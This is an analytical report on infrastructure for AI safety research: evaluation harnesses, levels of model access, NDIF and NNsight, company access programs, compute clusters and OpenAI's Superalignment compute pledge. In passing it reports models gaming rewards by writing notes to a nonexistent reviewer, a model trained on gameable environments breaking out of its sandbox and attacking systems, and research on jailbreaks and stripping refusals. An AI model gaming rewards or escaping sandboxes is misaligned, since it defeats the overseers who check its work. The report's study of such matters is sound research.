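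Sharing an evaluation harness can reduce the average number of teams with wrong results while making it more likely that every team is wrong at once. Suppose ten teams each write their own harness, and each harness has an independent 20% chance of a serious hidden fault. On average two teams will get wrong results, but the chance that all ten will is about one in ten million. If they all adopt a better harness with only a 5% chance of such a fault, the average falls to half a team. But the chance that all ten are wrong rises to 5%, and nobody will have a conflicting result to alert them.

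A shared harness therefore reduces the usual number of errors but makes the whole field more likely to be wrong at once. A funder that diversifies its grants to avoid such field-wide errors could lose some of the benefit by having every grantee use the same harness. If one of the ten teams keeps its own harness, with the original 20% chance of a fault, the chance that all ten are wrong falls to 1%. This works only if the faults are independent. Two harnesses running SWE-bench Pro would have produced the same wrong results.

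Fixing the software also doesn't correct results already published. If the scorer was faulty, researchers can rescore the answers saved in the logs without paying to rerun the model. If a tool or a question was faulty, researchers have to rerun the model on the test, and someone has to find out who relied on the old result.

The maintainers of Inspect Evals now ask users who find a fault to upload logs that show it. Only people approved in advance can submit changes to the code, but anyone can add a test to a public register that links to code kept elsewhere. The register lets more people contribute tests without making one small team responsible for all of them, though quality may vary more.

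*Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for results rather than a common harness. Teams can keep their own software and convert their results into this format, which also records how they ran each test. If two harnesses give different results for the same model, other researchers can see the difference and look for the cause.

AI models are also making faults easier to find. OpenAI used AI agents to inspect tasks and run their tests, although human engineers still found more broken tasks. A funder could pay for such audits before an evaluation becomes popular. It could also pay a second team to independently rewrite any evaluation that companies or governments use to decide whether a model is safe to release. Most other evaluations matter too little to justify a second version.

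## Access to models: what each level allows

An evaluation harness needs a model to test, and an activation library needs a model whose internal computations researchers can inspect. The level of access therefore limits which agendas researchers can pursue with a model, and for the most advanced models, the developer sets that level.

Two papers provide the usual vocabulary. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted researchers' uses of models into five kinds: sampling text, fine-tuning, inspecting the internals, modifying the internals, and using background information such as training data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrowed terms from software testing. Black-box access means seeing only outputs, white-box access means seeing and changing everything in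 the model, and grey-box access is anything in between. They call access to background information "outside-the-box" access.

Together the two schemes give roughly six levels of access. The levels aren't strictly ordered, because a company can let customers fine-tune a model without showing them its activations, and a developer can publish weights but keep the training data secret.

### From text output to training data

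**Text output** is enough for most evaluations. Researchers can also use it to try out attacks by hand, or to test whether an attack developed on an open-weight model works on a closed one. But they can't study a company's filters separately from the model behind them, and they are likely to miss a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that only a particular unusual input triggers. Tests based on text output suit a funder who wants tools to last. They don't depend on a model's inner workings, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, so they should still work if developers abandon today's model designs.

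**Output probabilities** show how close a model came to answering differently. At each step a model gives every possible next token a score z, then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature sets how randomly a model chooses each token. Suppose two models refuse a dangerous request, and at a temperature of 1 the first token of the refusal has a probability of 0.99 in one model and 0.55 in the other (invented numbers). Near a temperature of zero, both models refuse every time, so their text looks equally safe, but the probabilities show that the second model is much closer to complying. Automated attacks can use the probabilities to measure whether each change to a prompt is helping. The probabilities don't explain why the model refuses.

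**Fine-tuning** is further training on examples that the researcher chooses. Nearly 75% of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample used it. It can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Researchers also use it to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. A basic fine-tuning service is enough for researchers who only need to supply examples, but others need to write their own loss function (the quantity that training minimises) or use reinforcement learning.

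Most interpretability research, including linear probes, sparse autoencoders and patching, requires access to **activations**. Researchers can sometimes change activations without seeing them, for instance by switching off part of a model and watching how its answers change. Systems that expose activations often also expose gradients, which measure how a small change at each point would affect the output. Access to gradients makes attacks considerably more efficient.

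**Full weights** let researchers do all of this on their own machines. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where outsiders can run any computation on a model but can't take a copy. In their comparison of techniques, full weights add only the ability to copy the parameters. So few experiments need a copy, but someone who has one can repeat an experiment in five years without asking for permission.

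**Training data and checkpoints** (copies of a model saved during training) help explain where a behaviour came from. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that without the data, it was hard to tell whether a model had copied a worrying behaviour from its training examples or generalised to it by itself. Another researcher published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed the model had been trained on human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that it hadn't.

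Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows what developers can do with this level of access. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, so it went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training. Later, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its training environments that models had gamed or could game. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Outsiders could try something similar on an open-weight model, but they couldn't use Anthropic's model or its real training tasks.

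Since 2024, it has also mattered whether a model's safeguards are on. Anthropic's released models have classifiers that block prohibited hacking work, but the company gives some evaluators versions with weaker safeguards. A researcher with a released model can test how well the whole system resists misuse, but can't measure the underlying model's full hacking ability.

### Experiments on a shared model

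The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers something close to de facto white-box access to large open-weight models. It works with NNsight, a library that separates an experiment's code from the code that runs the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how they provide this access.

The researcher writes ordinary Python code, but NNsight records each operation instead of running it immediately. The recorded operations form an intervention graph, a plan of which values to take from the model, what to do with them and where to put the results. In one example, the prompt is "The truth is the", and the plan sets three neurons in a Llama model to 10, which changes the model's answer from "truth" to "lie".

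A model's computation can be written as a graph of values V and operations A, to which an experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′. "Getters" are links from V to A′ that feed the model's values into the experiment. "Setters" are links from V′ to A that put the results back into the model. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same pass.

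NNsight sends this plan to NDIF, where a server runs it on an already loaded model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In the patching experiment on Dallas and Oakland, for example, the server could compute the difference between the scores for "Austin" and "Sacramento" and send back that one number instead of the activations. For experiments that edit activations, NDIF is much faster than Petals, an earlier system that sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back. The two are about equally fast without edits.

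Sharing a loaded model also saves memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ten groups need 1.4 terabytes if each loads its own copy, but only 140 gigabytes plus some working space if they share one. Each experiment then costs less, though the service remains partly rival because the groups still compete for chip time. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, for models with three billion parameters or more, running experiments remotely was faster than loading the model onto a private machine.

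Several people can safely share one copy of a model because each experiment's changes are temporary and nobody edits the original weights. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy.

NDIF can't host closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude unless their owners cooperate. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of service while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so.

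### Why so much interpretability research uses weak models

NDIF's designers supported the case for it by surveying 184 papers from a review of interpretability research. They looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, even though much better open-weight models had become available.

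This is good evidence of a gap between the models that researchers studied and the best ones they could have downloaded, but much weaker evidence that a lack of infrastructure caused it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think an earlier shortage of capable models explains part of the gap, and say that engineering and infrastructure barriers may also have contributed.

There are other possible causes. Some of the papers must have started before the better models came out. Researchers may also choose small, well-studied models because they are easier to understand thoroughly and come with tools and earlier results to build on. This would be a streetlight effect, and free computing might not change it. To separate these causes, NDIF could offer access by lottery and see whether the winners switched to larger models more often than the losers.

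Interviews give more direct evidence. Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all of them academics, said a lack of access often decided whether a project went ahead. One said their group had "just settled on other projects". Better access would therefore partly change which subjects researchers study, as it did with the mice. That could still be valuable. Seven interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in large models, and one questioned whether it was worth studying how a model does something it can't do reliably.

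Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues tested the demand for this kind of service in a European pilot (*eDIF*, 2025). They set up a version of NDIF at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and ran it for about six weeks in May and June 2025. They received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers from seven countries. Use grew steadily, to more than 700 requests on the busiest day. Participants rated onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and many preferred NNsight to TransformerLens, mainly because it could run experiments remotely.

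The hardware was modest, with eight chips that had 48 gigabytes of memory each. A 70-billion-parameter model took up five of them and an 8-billion-parameter model took up two. The system couldn't put two models on one chip, so GPT-2 small took up the last one, even though it has only 124 million parameters and needs less than a gigabyte. Splitting a model across chips sometimes caused crashes, and downloading activations was slow.

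GPT-2 small runs easily on a laptop, so hardware did not limit at least some of the participants who used it, though they may have been using it only to learn the system. The pilot also doesn't show what participants would have done without it. The 13 unsuccessful applicants would be a poor comparison group, since Heithoff and colleagues chose people partly for their expertise and their need for heavy computing.

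It is also difficult to tell how much research NDIF has produced. NDIF asks users to email when they publish work based on it, which could be used to count papers but not to measure their counterfactual effect. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress report on the American program for sharing AI resources with researchers, describes NDIF's insights in the future tense, as something it "will provide".

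### What companies offer

Company programs differ in what they let researchers do as well as in how much they give.

| Program | What researchers get | Who is eligible | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher credits | Up to $1,000 of API use on public models | Staff of universities and research organisations, and non-profits doing research | Normal usage policies; credits expire after a year |
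| Anthropic researcher credits | Usually $1,000 of API use on standard models, without fine-tuning | Researchers on safety topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | Normal usage policy |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | API credits, a stipend, computing support and mentoring, but no access to internal systems | People from many fields, chosen for ability rather than credentials | A substantial piece of research by February 2027 |
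| Thinking Machines Lab grants | Up to $50,000 of fine-tuning on open-weight models | People with a suitable safety project | Credits are for Tinker, the company's own service |
| Anthropic's pre-release testing | Unreleased models, sometimes with weaker safeguards | A very limited number of testing partners | Strict isolation and monitoring for cyber evaluations |

Small rules can matter a lot to researchers. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that people who change universities can't take their credits with them. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter, while Anthropic reviews them monthly. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands in a week and doesn't explain individual rejections. It lets researchers request access to some retired models at the standard price, which helps them repeat old experiments.

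OpenAI's fellowship lets fellows work closely with its staff for nearly five months, but their technical access consists of API credits and "other resources as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2026).

Thinking Machines Lab suggests using its grants to test whether safeguards survive deliberate tampering, whether narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, and whether a dangerous ability is absent or only hidden. Researchers can't properly answer these questions without fine-tuning. The company has released open-weight models, so it also benefits from learning how to make such models safer.

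Government institutes get the earliest access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British institutes with materially improving the security of its systems. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that close access helps the developer too. Most academics can't get similar access through the ordinary credit programs.

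### Which agendas benefit

Bucknall and Trager's count of 66 safety papers gives a rough idea of how unevenly API access serves different agendas.

| Research area | All papers | API only | Open-weight models | Developer's own access | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 2 |

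A third of the evaluation papers relied on an API alone, compared with none of the 25 interpretability papers. The exact shares are unreliable because the sample stops in April 2023 and contains a lot of company research. It began with papers from five AI organisations, then added papers that cited them. But the pattern follows from what the methods require, so a larger sample would probably show it too.

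In its API credit program, OpenAI lists interpretability among its interests and asks how its models work "mechanistically", but the credits don't give access to the models' activations. An interpretability researcher could use the credits to have a model label features found in another model, which is helpful but doesn't answer OpenAI's question.

Even evaluators may eventually need more than text. Anthropic is trying to work out whether the models involved in this summer's hacking incidents realised that they were attacking real systems. Its methods include rerunning the models in slightly altered environments and inspecting their internal states. An outsider with only text output could attempt a version of the reruns but could not inspect the internal states. If models get better at noticing tests, evaluators will probably face more questions about whether a model thought its situation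 was real.

Usage policies create another bias, in favor of well-connected researchers. A researcher who studies jailbreaks has to send the kind of prompts that companies try to block, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI exempts ordinary recipients of credits from its rules. Anthropic can make an exception for people who already work closely with one of its employees, and it directs others who study jailbreaks to a bug bounty program. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal. Newcomers will therefore find some of this work harder, although the case for shared infrastructure relies partly on attracting them.

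Researchers also use models as assistants, not just as objects of study, and for that purpose text output is much closer to agenda-neutral. A mathematician working on theoretical alignment gets nothing from a model's activations but may get a lot from its help with a proof. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* raises the concern that people inside AI companies will increasingly have better models than people outside. It argues that closing this gap would let outsiders direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards making AI go well, whatever they decide to work on.

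By this standard, an ordinary subscription may be useful safety infrastructure. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI promises 100,000 researchers free access to its frontier models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, eligible fields include mathematics and computer science but not philosophy or economics, and applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published recently. These rules exclude many independent safety researchers. The program also doesn't remove the gap that the forum post warns about, since a company's own staff can use models it hasn't released.

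### When the supplier withdraws access

A company can stop offering access at any time. After the hacking incidents it disclosed on July 30, 2026, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. The pause lasted "several weeks", according to Reuters, and the evaluations had resumed by August 31. Anthropic's own cyber evaluations stopped only briefly.

Anthropic had good reasons. Someone had mistakenly left Irregular's test environment connected to the internet, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic also admits it relied largely on one layer of protection when it needed several.

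Outside testers of these models now have to meet stricter conditions. By default, they must run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Before testing, they should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision. They should also check that every task is solvable, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for a way around it. During testing, an automatic monitor should end any run that exceeds its permitted limits and alert a person.

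These conditions seem sensible, but a government institute can meet them more easily than a university group. Shared software could reduce the difference. If an evaluation harness included a sandbox and monitor that several companies accepted, each new group wouldn't have to build its own.

Governments can disrupt access too. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its latest models during a crackdown by the Trump administration. Earlier that month it had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). Dozens of security leaders warned that the government's action could weaken American cyber defences (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

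These interruptions count against treating company access as a hedge. A company or government is most likely to restrict access just after a model has done something alarming, which is when outside research may be most useful. The summer pause was short and affected only one kind of research, so it did limited damage. A longer pause could leave a funder's grantees with salaries and software but no suitable model to study.

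Researchers who depend on a company may also hesitate to criticise it, even if the company never puts pressure on them. Anthropic reserves the right to reject applications for any reason, so a critic it turned down couldn't tell whether the criticism was the cause. OpenAI asks researchers to read its sharing and publication policy before they apply. Before paying for work that relies on a company's access program, a funder should check whether the company can review, delay or block the results.

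Access to published weights is far more secure, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But the developer can stop publishing weights for new models, and research on an old open-weight model may not apply to the most capable closed models.

### Proposals for dependable access

Companies limit access mainly to prevent misuse, to stop rivals or criminals from stealing their models, and to protect commercial secrets. Free programs also cost money to run, and Anthropic says it excludes unreleased models from its credit program partly to keep the program sustainable.

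Casper and colleagues argue that companies can give auditors much deeper access without handing over the weights. An auditor could run experiments through a specially designed API, as NDIF's users do, or work in a secure room at the company. Contracts could forbid leaks, as they do for auditors in other industries. These measures don't eliminate the risk, and fine-tuning is especially delicate because it can remove a model's safeguards.

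Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" for trusted outsiders. It would show output probabilities, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available, and offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Researchers would also learn how each model was trained. This would serve alignment, evaluation and robustness research better than ordinary credits do. It would do less for interpretability, because its core features do not include access to activations.

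Even with better technical access, researchers would still depend on the company, because it would choose the users. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that a trusted, neutral third party could decide which uses of a model to allow, and that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) calls on policymakers to create an independently mediated access program. It also asks companies for safe harbour policies, which protect researchers from punishment for good-faith work that would otherwise break the rules.

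*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that companies, evaluators and governments use the same definitions of access levels, and that security concerns not hinder safety-critical evaluations. Anthropic's pause shows that the second recommendation can be hard to follow when the evaluation itself is the security problem.

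A philanthropic funder can't force companies to do any of this, but it could pay for the neutral mediator and the secure software, which researchers working on many agendas would use. A large enough funder could also negotiate on behalf of all its grantees for notice before a company withdraws access, a fixed model version for the length of a project, and freedom to publish. Individual researchers with $1,000 in credits have little chance of getting such terms.

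## Safety-dedicated compute: who decides what it is used for

A funder that supplies its own chips doesn't need an AI company's permission for each experiment, but it has to decide who can use them. Chip time used by one project is unavailable to others, and even a large cluster has a limited supply. The Center for AI Safety's 256 chips, for example, provide about 2.24 million chip-hours a year (256 × 24 × 365). So a funder that buys chips to avoid choosing between agendas may still have to make that choice when it writes the rules for sharing them.

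The choice matters less when chips would otherwise be idle, because no other user loses computing time. But machine-learning researchers work towards the same few conference deadlines, so they tend to want chips at the same time.

### Ways of sharing chip time

Most funders use expert review, in which applicants describe a project and reviewers pick the best. Reviewers can deliberately support a neglected agenda, but they can also turn one down because they don't believe in it. Review is also slow. Applications for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project closed on 10 September 2025, according to the institute's *How to apply*. The institute announced the winners more than five months later, on 19 February 2026.

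Allocating compute by eligibility list is quicker than comparing every experiment with every other. The Kempner Institute (2024), an AI research centre at Harvard, gives cluster access to its faculty and members of their labs, and to its fellows and students. Some of them may use it only for projects related to the institute's work. But the institute has already favored some agendas by choosing whom to appoint.

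Another rule is first come, first served. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, came close to this in 2025, when it collected applications monthly until it had allocated all access to its cluster. This rule favours people who hear about the offer early and have a project ready. They are probably more often in established groups than in new ones.

The proposal for a research commons, which grew out of *From a grants economy to a gifts economy*, would abolish project review. Modelled on universal basic income, it would let everyone in a defined research community use a common pool of computing, datasets and models without first proving that they deserved it. One reason, also given in the earlier post, is that a committee is unlikely to know enough to choose well. Another is that researchers would save time. The proposal cites a 2018 survey in which principal investigators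 spent 16% of their working time preparing proposals. A large, varied group of users might also defend the commons if a funder wanted to cut its budget.

Critics of the proposal object that without a gate, almost all the resources would go to work the funder wouldn't approve of. Suppose 350 safety researchers share 2.24 million chip-hours a year equally, each getting 6,400. If 3,150 people with other interests join them, everyone's share falls to 640 hours, and safety research gets a tenth of the total. Small rations might prevent dangerous uses, but they don't keep the resources for safety research. The revised proposal therefore combines a ration with a limit on the type of use, and still involves no judgement of merit.

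That limit brings back part of the choice between agendas, because someone has to decide which work counts as safety. Equal rations aren't neutral in practice either, because a theorist may leave most of 6,400 hours unused, while a group that trains models could use them up in a week.

A lottery among eligible applicants removes the influence of reviewers' preferences and, as with the mouse studies, makes it easier to measure what access achieves. But it reproduces the mix of people who apply. Suppose there are 40 places for 100 applicants, of whom 70 work on robustness, 25 on interpretability and 5 on a neglected agenda. On average the neglected agenda gets two places, and there is a 7% chance that it gets none. The funder could reserve five places for that agenda, but would then be choosing between agendas again.

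A funder that wants to hedge should probably make that choice openly. It could let reviewers or a lottery allocate most of the hours, and reserve a fixed share for agendas that few applicants represent. Any reserved hours left unused would return to the common pool.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened its cluster in February 2023. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 servers in Oracle's cloud, each with eight A100 chips, so CAIS presumably rents the chips.

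The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has narrowed access to its compute cluster. Anyone could apply through an earlier form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, although it described the offer as "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited. CAIS has since closed that form and now accepts new outside applicants only if they already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. An independent researcher with a new idea therefore needs Schmidt Sciences to fund it before CAIS will consider running it.

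Once CAIS staff approve a project, its members face no cap on chips or chip-hours, according to CAIS. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators without asking. Access lasts one or two four-month periods, with reviews in February, June and October, just after the deadlines of three large machine-learning conferences. When researchers ask for more time, CAIS considers the new proposal and what they have already produced on the cluster. People in training programs and other early-career researchers typically get more limited access.

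These rules suit groups that regularly write conference papers. A researcher who spends eight months finding out that an idea doesn't work will have less to show at the review, even if the result is useful. The rules are also a poor fit for newcomers, who in the Landsat study did much of the work on neglected subjects.

The scheduling software also affects which research is practical. It gives low priority to jobs that need many chips, and jobs normally stop after 48 hours, though CAIS can make exceptions. Each server has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, which is plenty for a model with 70 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs four servers, an eighth of the cluster. The priority rule is reasonable because small jobs delay other people less, but it makes research harder on the largest open-weight models, which are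 the most similar to the models that safety researchers worry about.

### What came out of it

The Center for AI Safety's published counts differ mainly because they come from different dates. *AISN #28*, its newsletter reviewing 2023, reports around 200 users, 63 projects and 32 papers as of November 2023. *AISN #45* (2024) reports around 350 researchers, 109 papers and over 4,000 citations by the end of 2024. The paper totals agree, since *AISN #45* credits 77 of the 109 papers to 2024, leaving the 32 reported earlier.

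That is about 37 citations per paper, although a few famous papers may account for much of the total. These numbers don't show what researchers would have done without the cluster. When CAIS surveyed its users in 2023, 70% of the labs that replied said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their research. These answers suggest a real effect, but the labs had a reason to praise a free service they wanted to keep.

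CAIS's website describes eight papers that used the cluster, and its 2024 review names four more. The table sorts these 12 by subject.

| Subject | Papers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking or strengthening safeguards | 4 | Automated jailbreaks (two papers), removed a model's refusals by cheap fine-tuning, trained models to withstand unforeseen failures |
| Testing models' behaviour | 3 | Measured ethical behaviour and trustworthiness, including the trustworthiness of compressed models |
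| Protecting ordinary software | 2 | Detected Android malware and vulnerable code |
| Detecting lies | 1 | Asked a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie |
| Removing knowledge | 1 | Made a model "unlearn" chosen information |
| How models generalise | 1 | Found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A" |

CAIS chose these papers for display, so the shares are only a rough guide. The table has no interpretability papers, but a longer list on the website includes five papers co-written by David Bau of Northeastern University, whose group leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, and one co-written by Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens. The cluster has clearly served interpretability as well as robustness and evaluation. None of the 12 papers is a theoretical study or a test of AI control.

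CAIS tells applicants that it is particularly keen on adversarial robustness and transparency, and this pattern is close to those preferences. That doesn't prove the preferences caused the pattern, because robustness researchers also need a lot of chip time and may have applied more often. Which projects get compute also depends on how the funder defines safety. The malware papers use machine learning to protect computers, which is valuable, but a funder worried about AI systems with goals of their own might not have supported them.

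One result, HarmBench, had influence beyond citations. It is a standard test of how well models resist attempts to extract harmful content, and its team appears on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) list of cluster users. CAIS says the American and British safety institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. But HarmBench was CAIS's own project, so CAIS would probably have found the chips for it even without opening the cluster to anyone else.

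### Computing as an optional part of a grant

The Alignment Project gives researchers money and offers computing as an extra. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before experts reviewed the full proposals. It funded 60 projects, about one in 13 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI, and the £27 million total works out to an average of £450,000 per project.

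The announcement describes three of the projects, which need very different amounts of chip time. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, which requires training models. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They can develop much of the theory on paper, but they plan to test it "at meaningful scale". Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, and this work needs little or no chip time.

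The three examples show that theoretical work benefits from different kinds of support. Silverstein and Ganguli can use chips to test their predictions in a real model. Bergemann and Morris would probably get more from another researcher, or from API credits to have a model check proofs and run small simulations. The examples were chosen to show the portfolio's range, so a funder can't use them to estimate what share of the 60 need large amounts of computing. OpenAI, one of the project's funders, describes the computing as "optional".

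Money is more agenda-neutral than chip time because a researcher can spend it on either chip time or a mathematician's salary. The argument for earmarked computing therefore has to rest on price or convenience. A funder that buys in bulk may get a discount, and one support team can save dozens of groups from having to learn to run a cluster.

The Foresight Institute's nodes also combine funding with compute, but the institute has a much stronger preference about how people work. It gives priority to projects that rely mainly on AI to make progress, and to people who will regularly work in person at one of its two hubs. Typical grants are $30,000 to $100,000, and review takes about three months. Applicants should be able to show concrete results within one to three years. The topics include AI insurance, community-owned computers, nanotechnology and brain emulation. The nodes therefore cover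 subjects that CAIS's cluster does not, but a project that needs ten years or a researcher who can't move would be a poor fit.

General public programs have a different bias. The US National AI Research Resource shares computing and other AI resources with researchers in many sciences, so a safety project competes with projects in fields like medicine. Safety funders don't control which projects win. This could help an agenda that safety funders dislike but other scientists respect, though it would do little for one that both groups find strange.

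None of these programs is certain to continue. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open that summer. That round now looks unlikely, though the institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Promised compute may also fail to arrive. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

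*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that amount. It got a much smaller allocation from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

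OpenAI has said it continues to uphold the commitment. Critics reply that people had understood the compute to be for Superalignment, not for safety work across the company. Both sides can cite the announcement, in which OpenAI introduced the new team and the 20% commitment in the same sentence but also said it expected many teams to contribute.

The wording was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, a share of 1–2% in the first year would not have broken the promise, but the team no longer exists, so it can't receive the rest.

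Even on a strict reading, OpenAI's pledge would have given safety a shrinking share of the company's computing, because it covered only capacity secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity then and doubled it every year (invented numbers), the 20 units pledged for safety would fall from 20% of the total to 10% after one year and 1.25% after four.

Most of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, when the team lost the influence of Sutskever, who had voted for the removal. Another said the team had struggled from the beginning. On either account, how much computing the team got depended on how well its leaders could argue for it over other uses inside the company.

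A funder that accepts donated computing should ask for a specific number of chip-hours rather than a percentage of a company's capacity, which is hard for an outsider to check even when the company is trying to keep its word. The agreement should also set a minimum standard of chip, a delivery schedule, a named recipient and what the donor will pay if the chips don't arrive.

### Buying chips or giving credits

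A funder can avoid depending on a donor by buying chips or paying for cloud credits, which researchers spend on rented chips. Prices change quickly and vary by buyer, so this comparison assumes round figures that a funder should replace with real quotes.

Suppose a funder buys 64 current chips at $40,000 each, including a share of the servers and networking, for $2.56 million. Over three years it pays $0.42 million for electricity and space and $0.6 million for an engineer to maintain the cluster. At the end it sells the hardware for a quarter of the purchase price, or $0.64 million. The net cost is

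C = 2.56 + 0.42 + 0.60 − 0.64 = $2.94 million.

The cluster provides H = 64 × 24 × 365 × 3 ≈ 1.68 million chip-hours. If renting a similar chip costs p dollars an hour, owning is cheaper when researchers use more than a share

u = C / (p × H)

of the available hours. At $2.50 an hour, u is 70%. That is achievable, but only if researchers keep the chips busy between conference deadlines. With credits they can all rent extra chips in the same busy week, and the funder pays nothing for the quiet weeks.

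Chips also become outdated as newer ones do the same calculations for less money. A funder that gives credits benefits from this every year, while an owner keeps using the chips it bought. If the rental price of the same amount of computing falls by 25% a year from $2.50, it averages about $1.93 over the three years, and the break-even share rises to 91%. If the old chips are also worthless at the end, owning costs more even when they are never idle.

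Prices could instead rise because AI companies are competing for chips. At an average of $3.50 an hour, owning pays off even if the chips are busy only half the time. An owned cluster is therefore a hedge against expensive computing, a real risk for a funder whose grantees all rent, but not against choosing the wrong agenda. Credits are more flexible for that purpose, especially if researchers can also spend them on API access.

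Counting operations gives a sense of what research this budget allows. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. These estimates assume each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. AI companies rarely say how much computing their largest training runs use, so the last row assumes 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

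| Job | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | $7 |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | $210 |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 4,100 | $10,000 |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | $1 million |
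| Assumed frontier training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $870 million |

Real projects need more compute, because researchers repeat experiments and some runs fail. Even at ten times these amounts, the cluster could support hundreds of fine-tuning studies, along with attacks on open-weight models, experiments on activations, and control experiments in which one open-weight model monitors another. Groups could also train small models from scratch to see how a behaviour develops. But a single 70-billion-parameter training run would use about a quarter of the cluster's hours over three years.

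Projects on CAIS's cluster appear to be of a similar scale. Even if the cluster ran constantly in 2024, it provided an average of at most about 29,000 chip-hours for each of the year's 77 papers, equivalent to a little over three chips running all year.

The assumed frontier run would use about 200 times as much compute as the 64 chips could supply in three years. No plausible philanthropic cluster would be large enough for outsiders to repeat such a run with one change to see whether a dangerous tendency disappears. They can run this experiment on small models, but they will have to guess whether the result holds for large ones.

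Storage can limit a project as much as chips can. The activations stored for the first Gemma Scope project would fill the 870 terabytes of file storage on CAIS's cluster about 26 times. A group attempting something similar would have to process and discard the activations in batches, or ask a company with more storage for space.

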